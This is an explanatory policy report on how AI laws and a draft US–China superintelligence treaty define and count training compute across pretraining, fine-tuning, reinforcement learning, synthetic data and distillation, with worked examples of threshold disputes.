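"Unstated" in this table means the text neither includes nor excludes the activity by name. The distillation column covers the student model's own training, and the next column covers the training of its teacher model.

| Text and threshold | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data generation | Distillation | Teacher's own training | Who counts |
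|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (10^26) | Yes | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Company |
| SB 1047, vetoed (10^26) | Yes | Separate limit of 3 × 10^25 | Unclear | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Developer |
| EU AI Act with Recital 111 (10^25) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes | Yes, by implication | Unstated | Provider |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 (10^25) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not training reward models | Only if the data is not public | Yes | No | Provider, to within 30% |
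| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 (10^26) | Yes | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Separate $5 million test | Not added, but the teacher had to be a frontier model | Developer |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 (10^26) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Developer |

The later texts agree on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the earliest one left open. They differ most over work that improves a model without changing its weights directly, such as generating its training data or training the teacher model it learns from. A developer can use these techniques to make a capable model with much less counted computation.

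### Why lawmakers count computation

The Commission chose computation partly for convenience. Computation usually rises in proportion to both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so one figure can stand in for two, and providers can estimate it fairly easily. Developers also know roughly how much computation they will use before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips. The EU can therefore require a provider to give notice within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold, even if training has not finished. A rule based on what a model can do would apply only once someone had built and tested the model.

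The main criticism is that computation measures what went into a model rather than what it can do, which is the source of the danger. The guidelines describe computation as an "imperfect proxy". A program trained with 10^24 FLOP only to play chess is not a general-purpose model, even though it used ten times the 10^23 threshold that helps to identify one. A more serious error is to miss a dangerous model because better algorithms or distillation kept its training below a threshold, which was Newsom's objection to SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold as SB 1047 but mainly requires disclosure. Its findings state that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future.

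Defenders reply that the threshold only selects models for closer attention. This is a good defence of the European system, because a provider above 10^25 FLOP can try to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones, though it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold and adjust the number as algorithms improve. The defence is weaker for the state laws, which have no comparable way to cover a dangerous small model or exempt a harmless large one.

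President Trump's *Executive Order 14409*, signed on 2 June 2026, relies on classified benchmarking instead of a FLOP count. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that this process determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on its abilities in cyber operations. This measures a danger directly, but outsiders cannot check a classified test, and a model has to exist before anyone can test it.

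California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. The present definition does fairly well on the first point but poorly on the second. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

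The number of models above each threshold is also uncertain. In July 2025, when the European guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. The higher thresholds cover far fewer. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* plots Epoch AI's estimates against California's 10^26 threshold, which the largest training runs probably crossed only in 2025. More models will have passed it since. Outsiders' counts also depend on what the estimates include, because an estimate based on a model's size and pretraining data leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation.

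## Fine-tuning, distillation, synthetic data and continued pretraining: what counts as training

Training a language model and using one both require a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training also requires comparing the model's prediction with the correct token and running a backward pass to work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. The total is the 6 in the European Commission's estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens. Writing text needs only the forward pass, so it takes about a third as many operations per token as training.

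An inspector who found a data centre running nothing but forward passes could not conclude that no training was going on. The company might be answering customers, but it might also be writing data for its next model or collecting practice attempts for reinforcement learning. The operations are the same, and only the use of the output makes them part of training. ### Fine-tuning and continued pretraining

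Fine-tuning and continued pretraining (which some developers call mid-training) use the same operation, so engineers usually tell them apart by whether the data is small and specialized or large and broad. But no agreed size separates the two, and engineers can disagree about whether a huge collection of computer code is broad or specialized.

Developers themselves draw the line in different places. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, an American company, built a coding model on Kimi K2.5, whose parameters the Chinese developer Moonshot had published. Cursor's "continued pretraining" had three phases, the last of which was a short period of fine-tuning on coding tasks. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured every stage of making Olmo 3, a family of open models. They counted one fine-tuning stage as part of the "shared base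 model" because both the reasoning and the instruction-following versions start from it.

Developers also choose the order of the stages. In the experiments in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), a corpus of about 510 million tokens could form a separate middle stage or be mixed into pretraining and reinforcement learning. A definition that lists stages by name would describe these runs differently, even though they use the same corpus.

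Pistillo and Villalobos propose to separate minor fine-tuning from retraining by amount. Their starting point is a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, in which the loss, a model's average error in predicting text, varied by about 1% through chance. A fall of 2% is therefore unlikely to be a fluke. They take loss to fall in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% fall needs

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

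times the original compute. They round the extra 14.4% up to 15% and suggest that fine-tuning should count towards a threshold only if it uses more than that share of the original training compute.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that enough compute could remove all of the loss. The curve in the Chinchilla paper levels off at a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. If a model's loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, a 2% fall in loss means shrinking the 0.3 above the floor to 0.26, which takes about 2.6 times the compute. That would put the line at 160% additional compute, not 15%.

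A detectable fall in loss is also different from a new ability. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge an exception, a method that greatly improved a model's results with between 0.1% and 1% of its pretraining compute. Their threshold makes more sense as an administrative rule. When they wrote, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and one website offered more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Almost any minimum would have spared regulators from tracking them.

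Olmo 3 shows how hard the 15% line would be to apply, because the same published measurements can put its larger reasoning model on either side of it. For that model, which has 32 billion parameters, everything after pretraining took 15.9% as many chip-hours as pretraining did. If the middle stages count as part of the original training, the later work comes to only 10.4%. In training tokens, which track FLOP more closely, everything after pretraining comes to about 5%.

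Pistillo and Villalobos make a slip in one example, where they write that with a 15% line, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would become subject to the US threshold of 10^26. Adding 15% to such a model gives only 1.7 × 10^25. To reach 10^26, the later training would have to use 5.7 times as much compute as the original, which must have seemed unlikely in early 2025. But Cursor's *Composer* page reports that 85% of the compute behind a newer model, Composer 2.5, went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, a ratio of 5.7 to 1.

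### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better ones more likely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a large example. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, mostly in coding, and the attempts averaged more than 100,000 tokens. For the larger of Xiaomi's two models, generating the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, adjusting the parameters for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%.

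An engineer who defines training as adjusting parameters could count only the 43.5%. Another could also count generating and scoring the model's attempts, because the model can't learn without them. Xiaomi also discarded tasks on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, because these left nothing to compare. The second engineer would probably count the computation used on those tasks too, since it was part of finding useful ones. The wider count measures effort better, but it includes a great deal of computation that changes no parameters.

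The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning depends even more on the unit. These are figures for the final version of Olmo 3's larger reasoning model:

| Measure | Reinforcement learning's share |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours, adjusting parameters only | 2% |
| Chip-hours, including the attempts | 8% |
| Energy, including the attempts | 6% |
| FLOP, including the attempts | About 0.4% |

The first three rows follow from Morrison and colleagues' measurements. The last is an estimate from their token counts, using six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token in an attempt. It leaves out discarded attempts and the extra work of handling long texts, so the true figure is somewhat higher. The gap exists because a model writes one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. The chips that adjusted the parameters also sat idle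 about three-quarters of the time, waiting for attempts.

Xiaomi's figures show the same pattern. By the Commission's formula, pretraining the larger model, which uses 42 billion parameters per token, on 30 trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning over the 30 steps that Xiaomi charts took about half a percent of that, but it cost $2.6 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a range of chip prices and efficiencies for Chinese developers. At those rates, pretraining would have cost between $9 million and $42 million, so reinforcement learning cost between 6% and 29% as much as pretraining.

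This matters for the hardware method in the Commission's guidelines, which multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and an assumed utilization rate. An engineer who applied pretraining's utilization rate to reinforcement learning would overstate its FLOP many times over. Another engineer, also acting in good faith, could calculate a much smaller total for the same run from token counts.

The highest published shares come from companies that start with another developer's model. Cursor reports 85% for Composer 2.5, and the marketing firm Digital Applied relays a statement that post-training for the earlier Composer 1.5 used more compute than its base model's pretraining. Cursor's 85% includes continued pretraining and is given without a FLOP total, so it does not show how much compute reinforcement learning alone used.

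There is less evidence for the leading closed models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a "massive shift" from scaling up pretraining to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks. It attributes this to post-training. If so, the model trained with more FLOP is not reliably the more capable one, even within one company.

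It is also unclear how far the shift should go. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared ways of dividing a given budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. For the larger models tested, more reinforcement learning hardly improved the chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts, and more pretraining could do better. Even the results for the larger models may be a poor guide to commercial ones.

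### Synthetic data

A developer makes synthetic data by having one model write text and often discarding the weaker samples, then trains another model on the rest. Writing the text doesn't change the first model's parameters, so one engineer would regard this step as obtaining training material rather than as training. Another would object that the developer used its own chips solely to improve the new model.

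Preparing training data can take a lot of compute. For Olmo 3, the team used about 4.9 million chip-hours on a government supercomputer to generate training data and filter practice tasks. These chips differ from the ones used for training, so the hours are not comparable, but carbon emissions allow a rough comparison. Morrison and colleagues estimate 675 tonnes for this work and 647 tonnes for all the final training runs together. The runs produced four models, so an engineer who counts the data work would also have to decide how to divide it among them.

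*It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained in a single stage, with no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The French company Pleias and its academic partners expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic questions, reasoning and answers, then trained the models on this corpus. A 600-million-parameter model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models trained on ordinary documents, even after the researchers gave those two some fine-tuning.

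That comparison holds training compute roughly equal but leaves out the compute used to write the corpus, which could easily have been larger. The team used a 12-billion-parameter model to write the questions. If a model of that size had written the whole corpus, the writing would have taken about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The developer can spread this compute over many models, which is an argument for leaving it out, but the first model could not have been trained without it.

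### Distillation and model reuse

In distillation, a student model learns more from a teacher model's probabilities than from the teacher's written answers alone. The teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student to match those probabilities, so the student also learns which other tokens were nearly as likely.

An engineer could count only the student's training, add the computation used to run the teacher, or add the teacher's own training too. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, its forward passes take 20 operations for every 6 that go into training the student on the same text, so the student's training is less than a quarter of the combined computation for those two steps.

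Some recent methods make the teacher hard to identify. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company corrected specific mistakes during reinforcement learning by inserting a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model went wrong. The model with the hint then served as the teacher for the same model without it. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would count the same computation twice. The run also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so it combined reinforcement learning, distillation and training on synthetic data.

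After the main reinforcement learning, Xiaomi distilled several separate specialist models into one. It had trained some of these specialists by reinforcement learning and others on synthetic demonstrations. A count that starts with the final model would miss the training that went into the specialists.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about a factor of ten. They include two related reinforcement learning methods: kickstarting, in which trained agents guide a new agent that can surpass them, and reincarnation, which reuses earlier agents to speed up a new agent's training. They suggest lowering thresholds tenfold for models made in these ways, or covering any student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold.

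Their evidence gives a wide range:

- A chart of distilled language models shows the best of them matching ordinary ones with 60% less compute, which is a saving of 2.5 times.
- Orca, a model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- Kickstarted agents needed 9.6 times fewer steps.
- Reincarnated agents saved 10 to 15 times when they matched the earlier agent and 2 to 5 times when they surpassed it.

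Two other examples, TinyBERT and DistilBERT, show how much smaller a student can be, not how much less compute it needs. All of this work dates from before 2025, and much of it studied small models or agents quite unlike today's chatbots. Tenfold is plausible as an upper figure but too high as a standard correction, and it leaves out the teacher's training.

### Model expansion

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and training it further. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of training compute, again based on studies published before 2025. The 76% figure comes from an image model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two language models. They propose lowering the United States threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations when developers enlarge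 a trained model, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. A 76% saving would imply a threshold of 2.4 × 10^25.

The disagreement here is over when the training began. Suppose a developer trained a small model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP two years ago and now expands it with another 9 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 if the expanded model is the same model, grown larger, but only 9 × 10^24 if it is a new model that started from the old model's weights. The earlier training is still the reason the expanded model learned quickly, even if calling it new seems natural when it has ten times the parameters.

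### Extra computation at the time of use

A model can often do better if it writes out more reasoning before answering, or if a developer samples many answers and picks the best. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so most people wouldn't call this training. Pistillo and Villalobos would still count some of it, because it can substitute for training. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request than normal can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding.

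For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the paper puts the normal amount of inference compute at around 10^11 FLOP, which is roughly what it takes to produce one token, not a whole answer. In the paper's example, a developer raises this to 10^15 FLOP. The paper calls that an increase of three orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, but it is four. An increase of three would bring the figure to 10^14 and, by the paper's exchange rate between inference and training compute, lift the model from 10^24 to an effective 10^26 FLOP.

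The bigger problem with the proposal is that the amount can change after release. One customer may ask for a quick answer and another may run the same model for hours, so the developer could not say in advance whether it would exceed a threshold. The estimates also rest on experiments from before 2025. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some newer models keep improving well beyond the most compute per task that they used in training. If that is right, a test at release may miss abilities that appear only when somebody uses more compute. Epoch AI adds that when a model can solve a task by computing for longer, doing so often seems cheaper than further reinforcement learning.

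The same computation can also serve a customer and train the model. Cursor applies reinforcement learning to its Composer model, using customers' reactions to its answers as the reward, and releases an improved version several times a day. An engineer could count none of the computation that produces those answers as training, because the company would have answered the customers anyway, or all of it, because the model learned from the results.

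### One project with several totals

A hypothetical developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining, 2 × 10^24 on continued pretraining, 1 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the project crosses the threshold of 10^25 only if all four are counted as training.

| What the engineer counts | Total, in units of 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^25? |
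|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 | No |
| All work that trains this model | 9 | No |
| The same, plus generating the synthetic data | 10.5 | Yes |
| The same, plus the training of the teacher that wrote the data | 50.5 | Yes |

The first total is hard to defend under any rule that mentions fine-tuning or later modifications, but if a rule says only "the training run", that could still mean pretraining. The main dispute is between 9 and 10.5. If the developer kept one synthetic sample in ten and counted only the compute used to generate the kept samples, the total would be 9.15, still below the threshold.

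In the last row, a teacher trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP wrote the synthetic data. The argument for counting the teacher's training compute is that much of the student's ability comes from it, so a total of 9 or 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP is a poor measure of what the student can do. But if the teacher has ten students, the same 4 × 10^25 appears in ten totals, and a developer who pays for access to another company's model may not know how much compute went into it. One compromise would be to divide the teacher's training compute among its students according to how much each used the teacher. If the teacher does 10^26 FLOP of work over its lifetime and 1.5% of that goes into this student's data, the student's share of the teacher's training is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and its total is 11.1 × 10^24. This divides the compute fairly, but the total is no longer a good measure of the student's ability.

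Whether failed runs and experiments count as training makes an even larger difference. They took 82% of Olmo 3's chip-hours, excluding data generation. Reinforcement learning took 8% of the chip-hours for the larger reasoning model, but 17% for the whole project. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's over slightly later periods. If the invented project resembled Olmo 3, the experiments behind its 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training would have used roughly another 4 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as the teacher. These comparisons use money and chip-hours, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the gap in FLOP is probably smaller.

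Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the company's chief science officer. If any fell short of that figure by only 10% or 15%, the treatment of synthetic data could determine whether the American state thresholds apply.

### How "distillation" became an accusation

In 2026 American companies and agencies began to use "distillation" as the name of an offence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and regional access restrictions. But it also called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and noted that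 leading companies distil their own models.

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, as well as the three companies Anthropic had originally named, and said they had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

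More accusations followed that month. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's story, reports that Anthropic now accused seven developers, including Xiaomi, and attributed 151 million exchanges to an Alibaba operation. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale.

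China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States. It said the allegations reflected a double standard and an attempt to suppress competition, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

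The two governments were partly talking about different things. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and both Anthropic and the American agencies had said so. They objected to distillation without permission, through false accounts, hidden identities and broken terms of use. A general defence of the technique does not address that complaint, and calling the accusations "groundless" denies them without giving details. Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service, but outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts or what the buyers did with the answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not measure how much China's AI sector depends on distillation. The claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy is therefore harder to assess than the claim that it happened.

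A model's behaviour is weak evidence too. Denain and Wu mention a finding that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Z.ai may have trained it on Claude's answers, but Denain and Wu give the finding little weight because GLM-5 could also have learned this from ordinary web pages, which now contain a lot of text that Claude wrote.

The conduct in dispute would barely count toward a compute threshold. Training a model the size of Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion parameters for each token, on 10 billion tokens of another model's answers would take about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.02% of 10^25 FLOP. The accusation concerns where the data came from, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

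Counting a teacher model's training toward its student's total would create a different difficulty, because developers now build on models from other countries. Cursor openly built Composer on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, using parameters that Moonshot had published. If any of the disputed exchanges with Claude were used to train Kimi K2.5, a full count for Composer would have to include part of an American model's training, passed on through a Chinese one.

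## Draft AI treaties and the disputes their wording invites, 2025 to 2026

The United States and China have no treaty that limits AI training, but several research groups have drafted one. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues fear that artificial superintelligence could cause human extinction, so they want to stop everyone from building it until researchers know how to make it safe. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, supervises medium-sized ones, tracks AI chips and restricts some research.

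Scher and colleagues offer the draft as an illustration. They call their numbers guesses, leave many details to annexes and expect governments to negotiate their own text. Those governments would still have to define the same terms and would probably run into the same difficulties.

### Superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Article II defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system for that, so a government could always deny that its project aimed at superintelligence. The draft therefore requires the parties to presume this aim if a project breaks the training limits without explicit authorization from the coalition's technical body, which means an accuser has to prove only the run's size, not its purpose.

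The draft also handles future technology better than the ABM Treaty did. It defines AI by the tasks a system performs, much as Irish suggested defining an ABM system by its purpose. Scher and colleagues worried that a ban on machine learning alone would push researchers towards methods it didn't cover. They admit that their broad definition may cover harmless programs such as spellcheckers.

The word "superintelligence" acquired a second meaning in Washington on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI. It also gave Trump's science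 adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

The State Department, which would help negotiate any treaty, extended the change to its emails, speeches, websites and official titles in October. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) note in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department's cable preserved legal language. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

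The new usage would do little harm to a treaty with its own definition, because under the Vienna Convention a special meaning prevails if the parties intended it. A short joint statement without one would be more open to dispute. If the two presidents promised not to develop superintelligence, they would, in American official usage, be promising to give up AI altogether. An American official who later praised the country's progress in "Super Intelligence" would seem to be admitting a violation. Translators would need two separate Chinese terms, and the trouble over "develop" and *sozdavat* in the ABM Treaty suggests that they should agree on them before anyone signs.

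### The limits and the reasons for them

Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the run that first optimizes a model on large datasets, before anyone adapts it to a particular task or field. Post-training is any later run, as well as all training of a model that existed before the agreement.

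| Size of a single run | Rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Slightly below the leading models of August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if it is post-training | Banned | Stops large changes to powerful models that people have already downloaded |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs a report and approval in advance | Too large for a hobbyist to reach by accident |
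| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free | Models of this size have so far seemed harmless |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They count operations because these are fairly easy to define and measure. They add that treaties often use numerical caps, "preempting disputes that would otherwise hinge on differing interpretations of qualitative language". Their example is the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, but the superpowers still argued about that limit for years. A cap also sets only the amount allowed, so governments can still disagree about which operations to count and where one run ends and the next begins.

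The draft answers part of the first question with a rule about number formats. Chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, and shorter ones are faster but less precise. A developer must count both the operations it performed and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, and use the higher total. This stops it from halving its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The draft also refers to "mathematical operations", which probably covers the integer arithmetic that the EU's AI Act leaves out.

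But many training runs mix formats. Suppose a run uses 6 × 10^23 8-bit operations and 3 × 10^23 32-bit operations, and the developer converts them to 16-bit equivalents by length, as the draft does when it rates chips. Each 8-bit operation then counts as half a 16-bit operation, and each 32-bit operation counts as two. The run totals 9 × 10^23 operations both before and after conversion, which is legal. If the developer must instead take the higher figure for each operation separately, the 8-bit and 32-bit work each count as 6 × 10^23, and the run is illegal at 1.2 × 10^24. The draft's phrase "total operations" slightly favors comparing totals for the whole run, but adding one sentence to the draft would settle the matter.

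### Three runs instead of one

Suppose a company post-trains an existing model three times, using 6 × 10^22 FLOP each time. Each run is under the limit of 10^23 FLOP, but together they total 1.8 × 10^23. Article IV bans "any post-training run" above the limit, and no article provides for adding runs together.

A rival could argue that three rounds of work on one model are a single "computational process". It could add that the limit is meant to prevent large modifications, and that three medium-sized ones may change a model as much as one large one. The company would answer that the article refers to a run, in the singular, and that the EU had already shown how to write a "cumulative" rule. The company has the stronger argument from the text, but the limit's purpose favors the rival. The two sides in the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute divided in roughly the same way.

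The draft has a good safeguard here. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must hand over all its code and give supervised access to its data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Either could refuse the third run. The two governments would then argue about whether training may start, rather than whether someone has already cheated. No AI law passed so far gives a rival government comparable powers.

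The safeguard does not cover smaller runs. The company could do the same amount of work in 20 runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, and Article IV lets anyone conduct runs of that size "without oversight or approval". It would not need a monitored data centre, because the draft allows up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to go unmonitored. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 chips would finish each run in under a week and all 20 in a little over four months.

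Adding up the runs would create a different problem. Suppose three companies in three countries each improve the same published model in turn. If the limit applies to the model's total, the third company breaks the agreement because of the others' work, which it may not know about. If it applies to each company's own total, the three can take turns training the model without any of them reaching the limit. A compromise would be to add up all the training that companies in one country do on the same model within a year. Governments would still have to agree on when two models are the same.

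### Pretraining, post-training and older models

The limit for post-training is ten times lower, so a developer has a strong reason to call its work pretraining. Suppose it trains a new model on broad data with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, stops for six months, and then trains it with another 4 × 10^23 FLOP on more data of the same kind. If this is one interrupted pretraining run, the total of 9 × 10^23 FLOP is legal. If pretraining ended at the pause, the second part is post-training at four times the limit. The draft does not specify how long a run may pause.

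A developer could also claim the higher limit by mixing general reinforcement learning, normally a later stage, into the first run, because reinforcement learning counts as pretraining if it comes before any "task- or domain-specific adaptation". Its rival would reply that practising mathematics or coding problems is such an adaptation.

The rule on older models removes much of this uncertainty, since nobody has to determine which stage a model had reached. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. No treaty could recall the published copies, but it could stop companies from building much on them.

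The rule depends on when someone "created" a model. If a company has spent 7 × 10^23 FLOP on an unfinished model when the agreement takes effect, and needs 2 × 10^23 more, it can argue that the model does not exist until training ends. The whole run would then count as pretraining and, at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, stay below the 10^24 limit. A rival can answer that a partly trained model is already a working AI, so the remaining training is twice the post-training limit. Enlarging an old model would raise the same dispute, because the limit is ten times higher if the result counts as new.

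### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Generating training data does not change a model's parameters, so under the draft's definition it is not part of a training run. A developer could use 4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate data and 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train on it, and only the FLOP used for training would count.

The practice attempts in reinforcement learning are harder to classify. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^22 FLOP generating attempts and 4 × 10^22 adjusting an old model's parameters. Counted as reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which Article IV bans. The developer could instead generate all the attempts first, keep the best and fine-tune the model on them. It would then describe the first step as data generation and count only 4 × 10^22. The methods differ because in ordinary reinforcement learning the model makes new attempts as it improves. But a developer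 could repeat the second method in several rounds, and at some point the two would differ mostly in how they are described.

The draft agreement lets companies keep using existing models, and its technical checks would not detect a company using one to generate training data. One proposed check is to slow the connections between chips so that they can run a model but not train one, but a model running on those chips can still generate training data.

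A list of approved techniques offers more protection. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. A technique that nobody foresaw is therefore banned at that scale until the coalition approves it, so no government could argue, as the Reagan administration did about lasers, that silence meant permission. The inspectors also see the training data and could object to its source. Article II names "data generation" among the methods used to create leading models, but the other articles never use that defined term, so it is only a guess that the whitelist would cover it. Each entry would also need a definition, and New York's legislators ended up deleting their definition of distillation.

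### What the research restrictions mean for distillation

The limits would soon weaken without restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without asking permission. Article VIII therefore restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify.

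The article applies to research, not to the use of known methods, and does not mention distillation. A company that distils a model by a standard technique is therefore bound only by the training limits and, above 10^22 FLOP, by the whitelist. One odd result is that a company may use no more than 10^23 FLOP in one run to improve a powerful model from before the agreement but, with the inspectors' approval, may use almost 10^24 FLOP to train a new model from scratch on the old one's answers.

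Someone who invents a better form of distillation might fall under either of two clauses. One covers new training methods for general-purpose AI that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". The more natural reading is that "such systems" means general-purpose AI, in which case a distillation method that cut compute tenfold would surely qualify. But the phrase comes just after a mention of "superintelligent performance", so it would not be absurd for a researcher to claim that it refers only to systems approaching that level. A chatbot that took less compute to train would then fall outside the clause.

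The other clause covers training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Like the 1972 ban on "deliberate" concealment, it depends on purpose, in this case the researcher's. A method that makes a large model's abilities fit on a phone also brings them under a threshold, and the code would look the same for either purpose.

Scher and colleagues expected such questions, and Article VIII has the technical body's Research Controls division interpret the categories, answer researchers' queries and change the boundaries as the field develops. This is sensible, because no drafter could list every dangerous idea in advance. But it makes the numerical limits depend on words such as "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically", the kind of language the caps were meant to avoid.

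### Who would settle a dispute

The draft creates two main bodies. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, handles inspections, the whitelist and technical definitions. An Executive Council sits above it, initially with two members, the United States and China. The council's "proactive" decisions need consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

Under Article XI, a government that suspects a violation or finds a situation ambiguous notifies the other side. The other side must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If this doesn't resolve the concern, the complaining government can take the matter to the council, which can ask the technical body for documents, closed technical sessions and recommendations. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra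 monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

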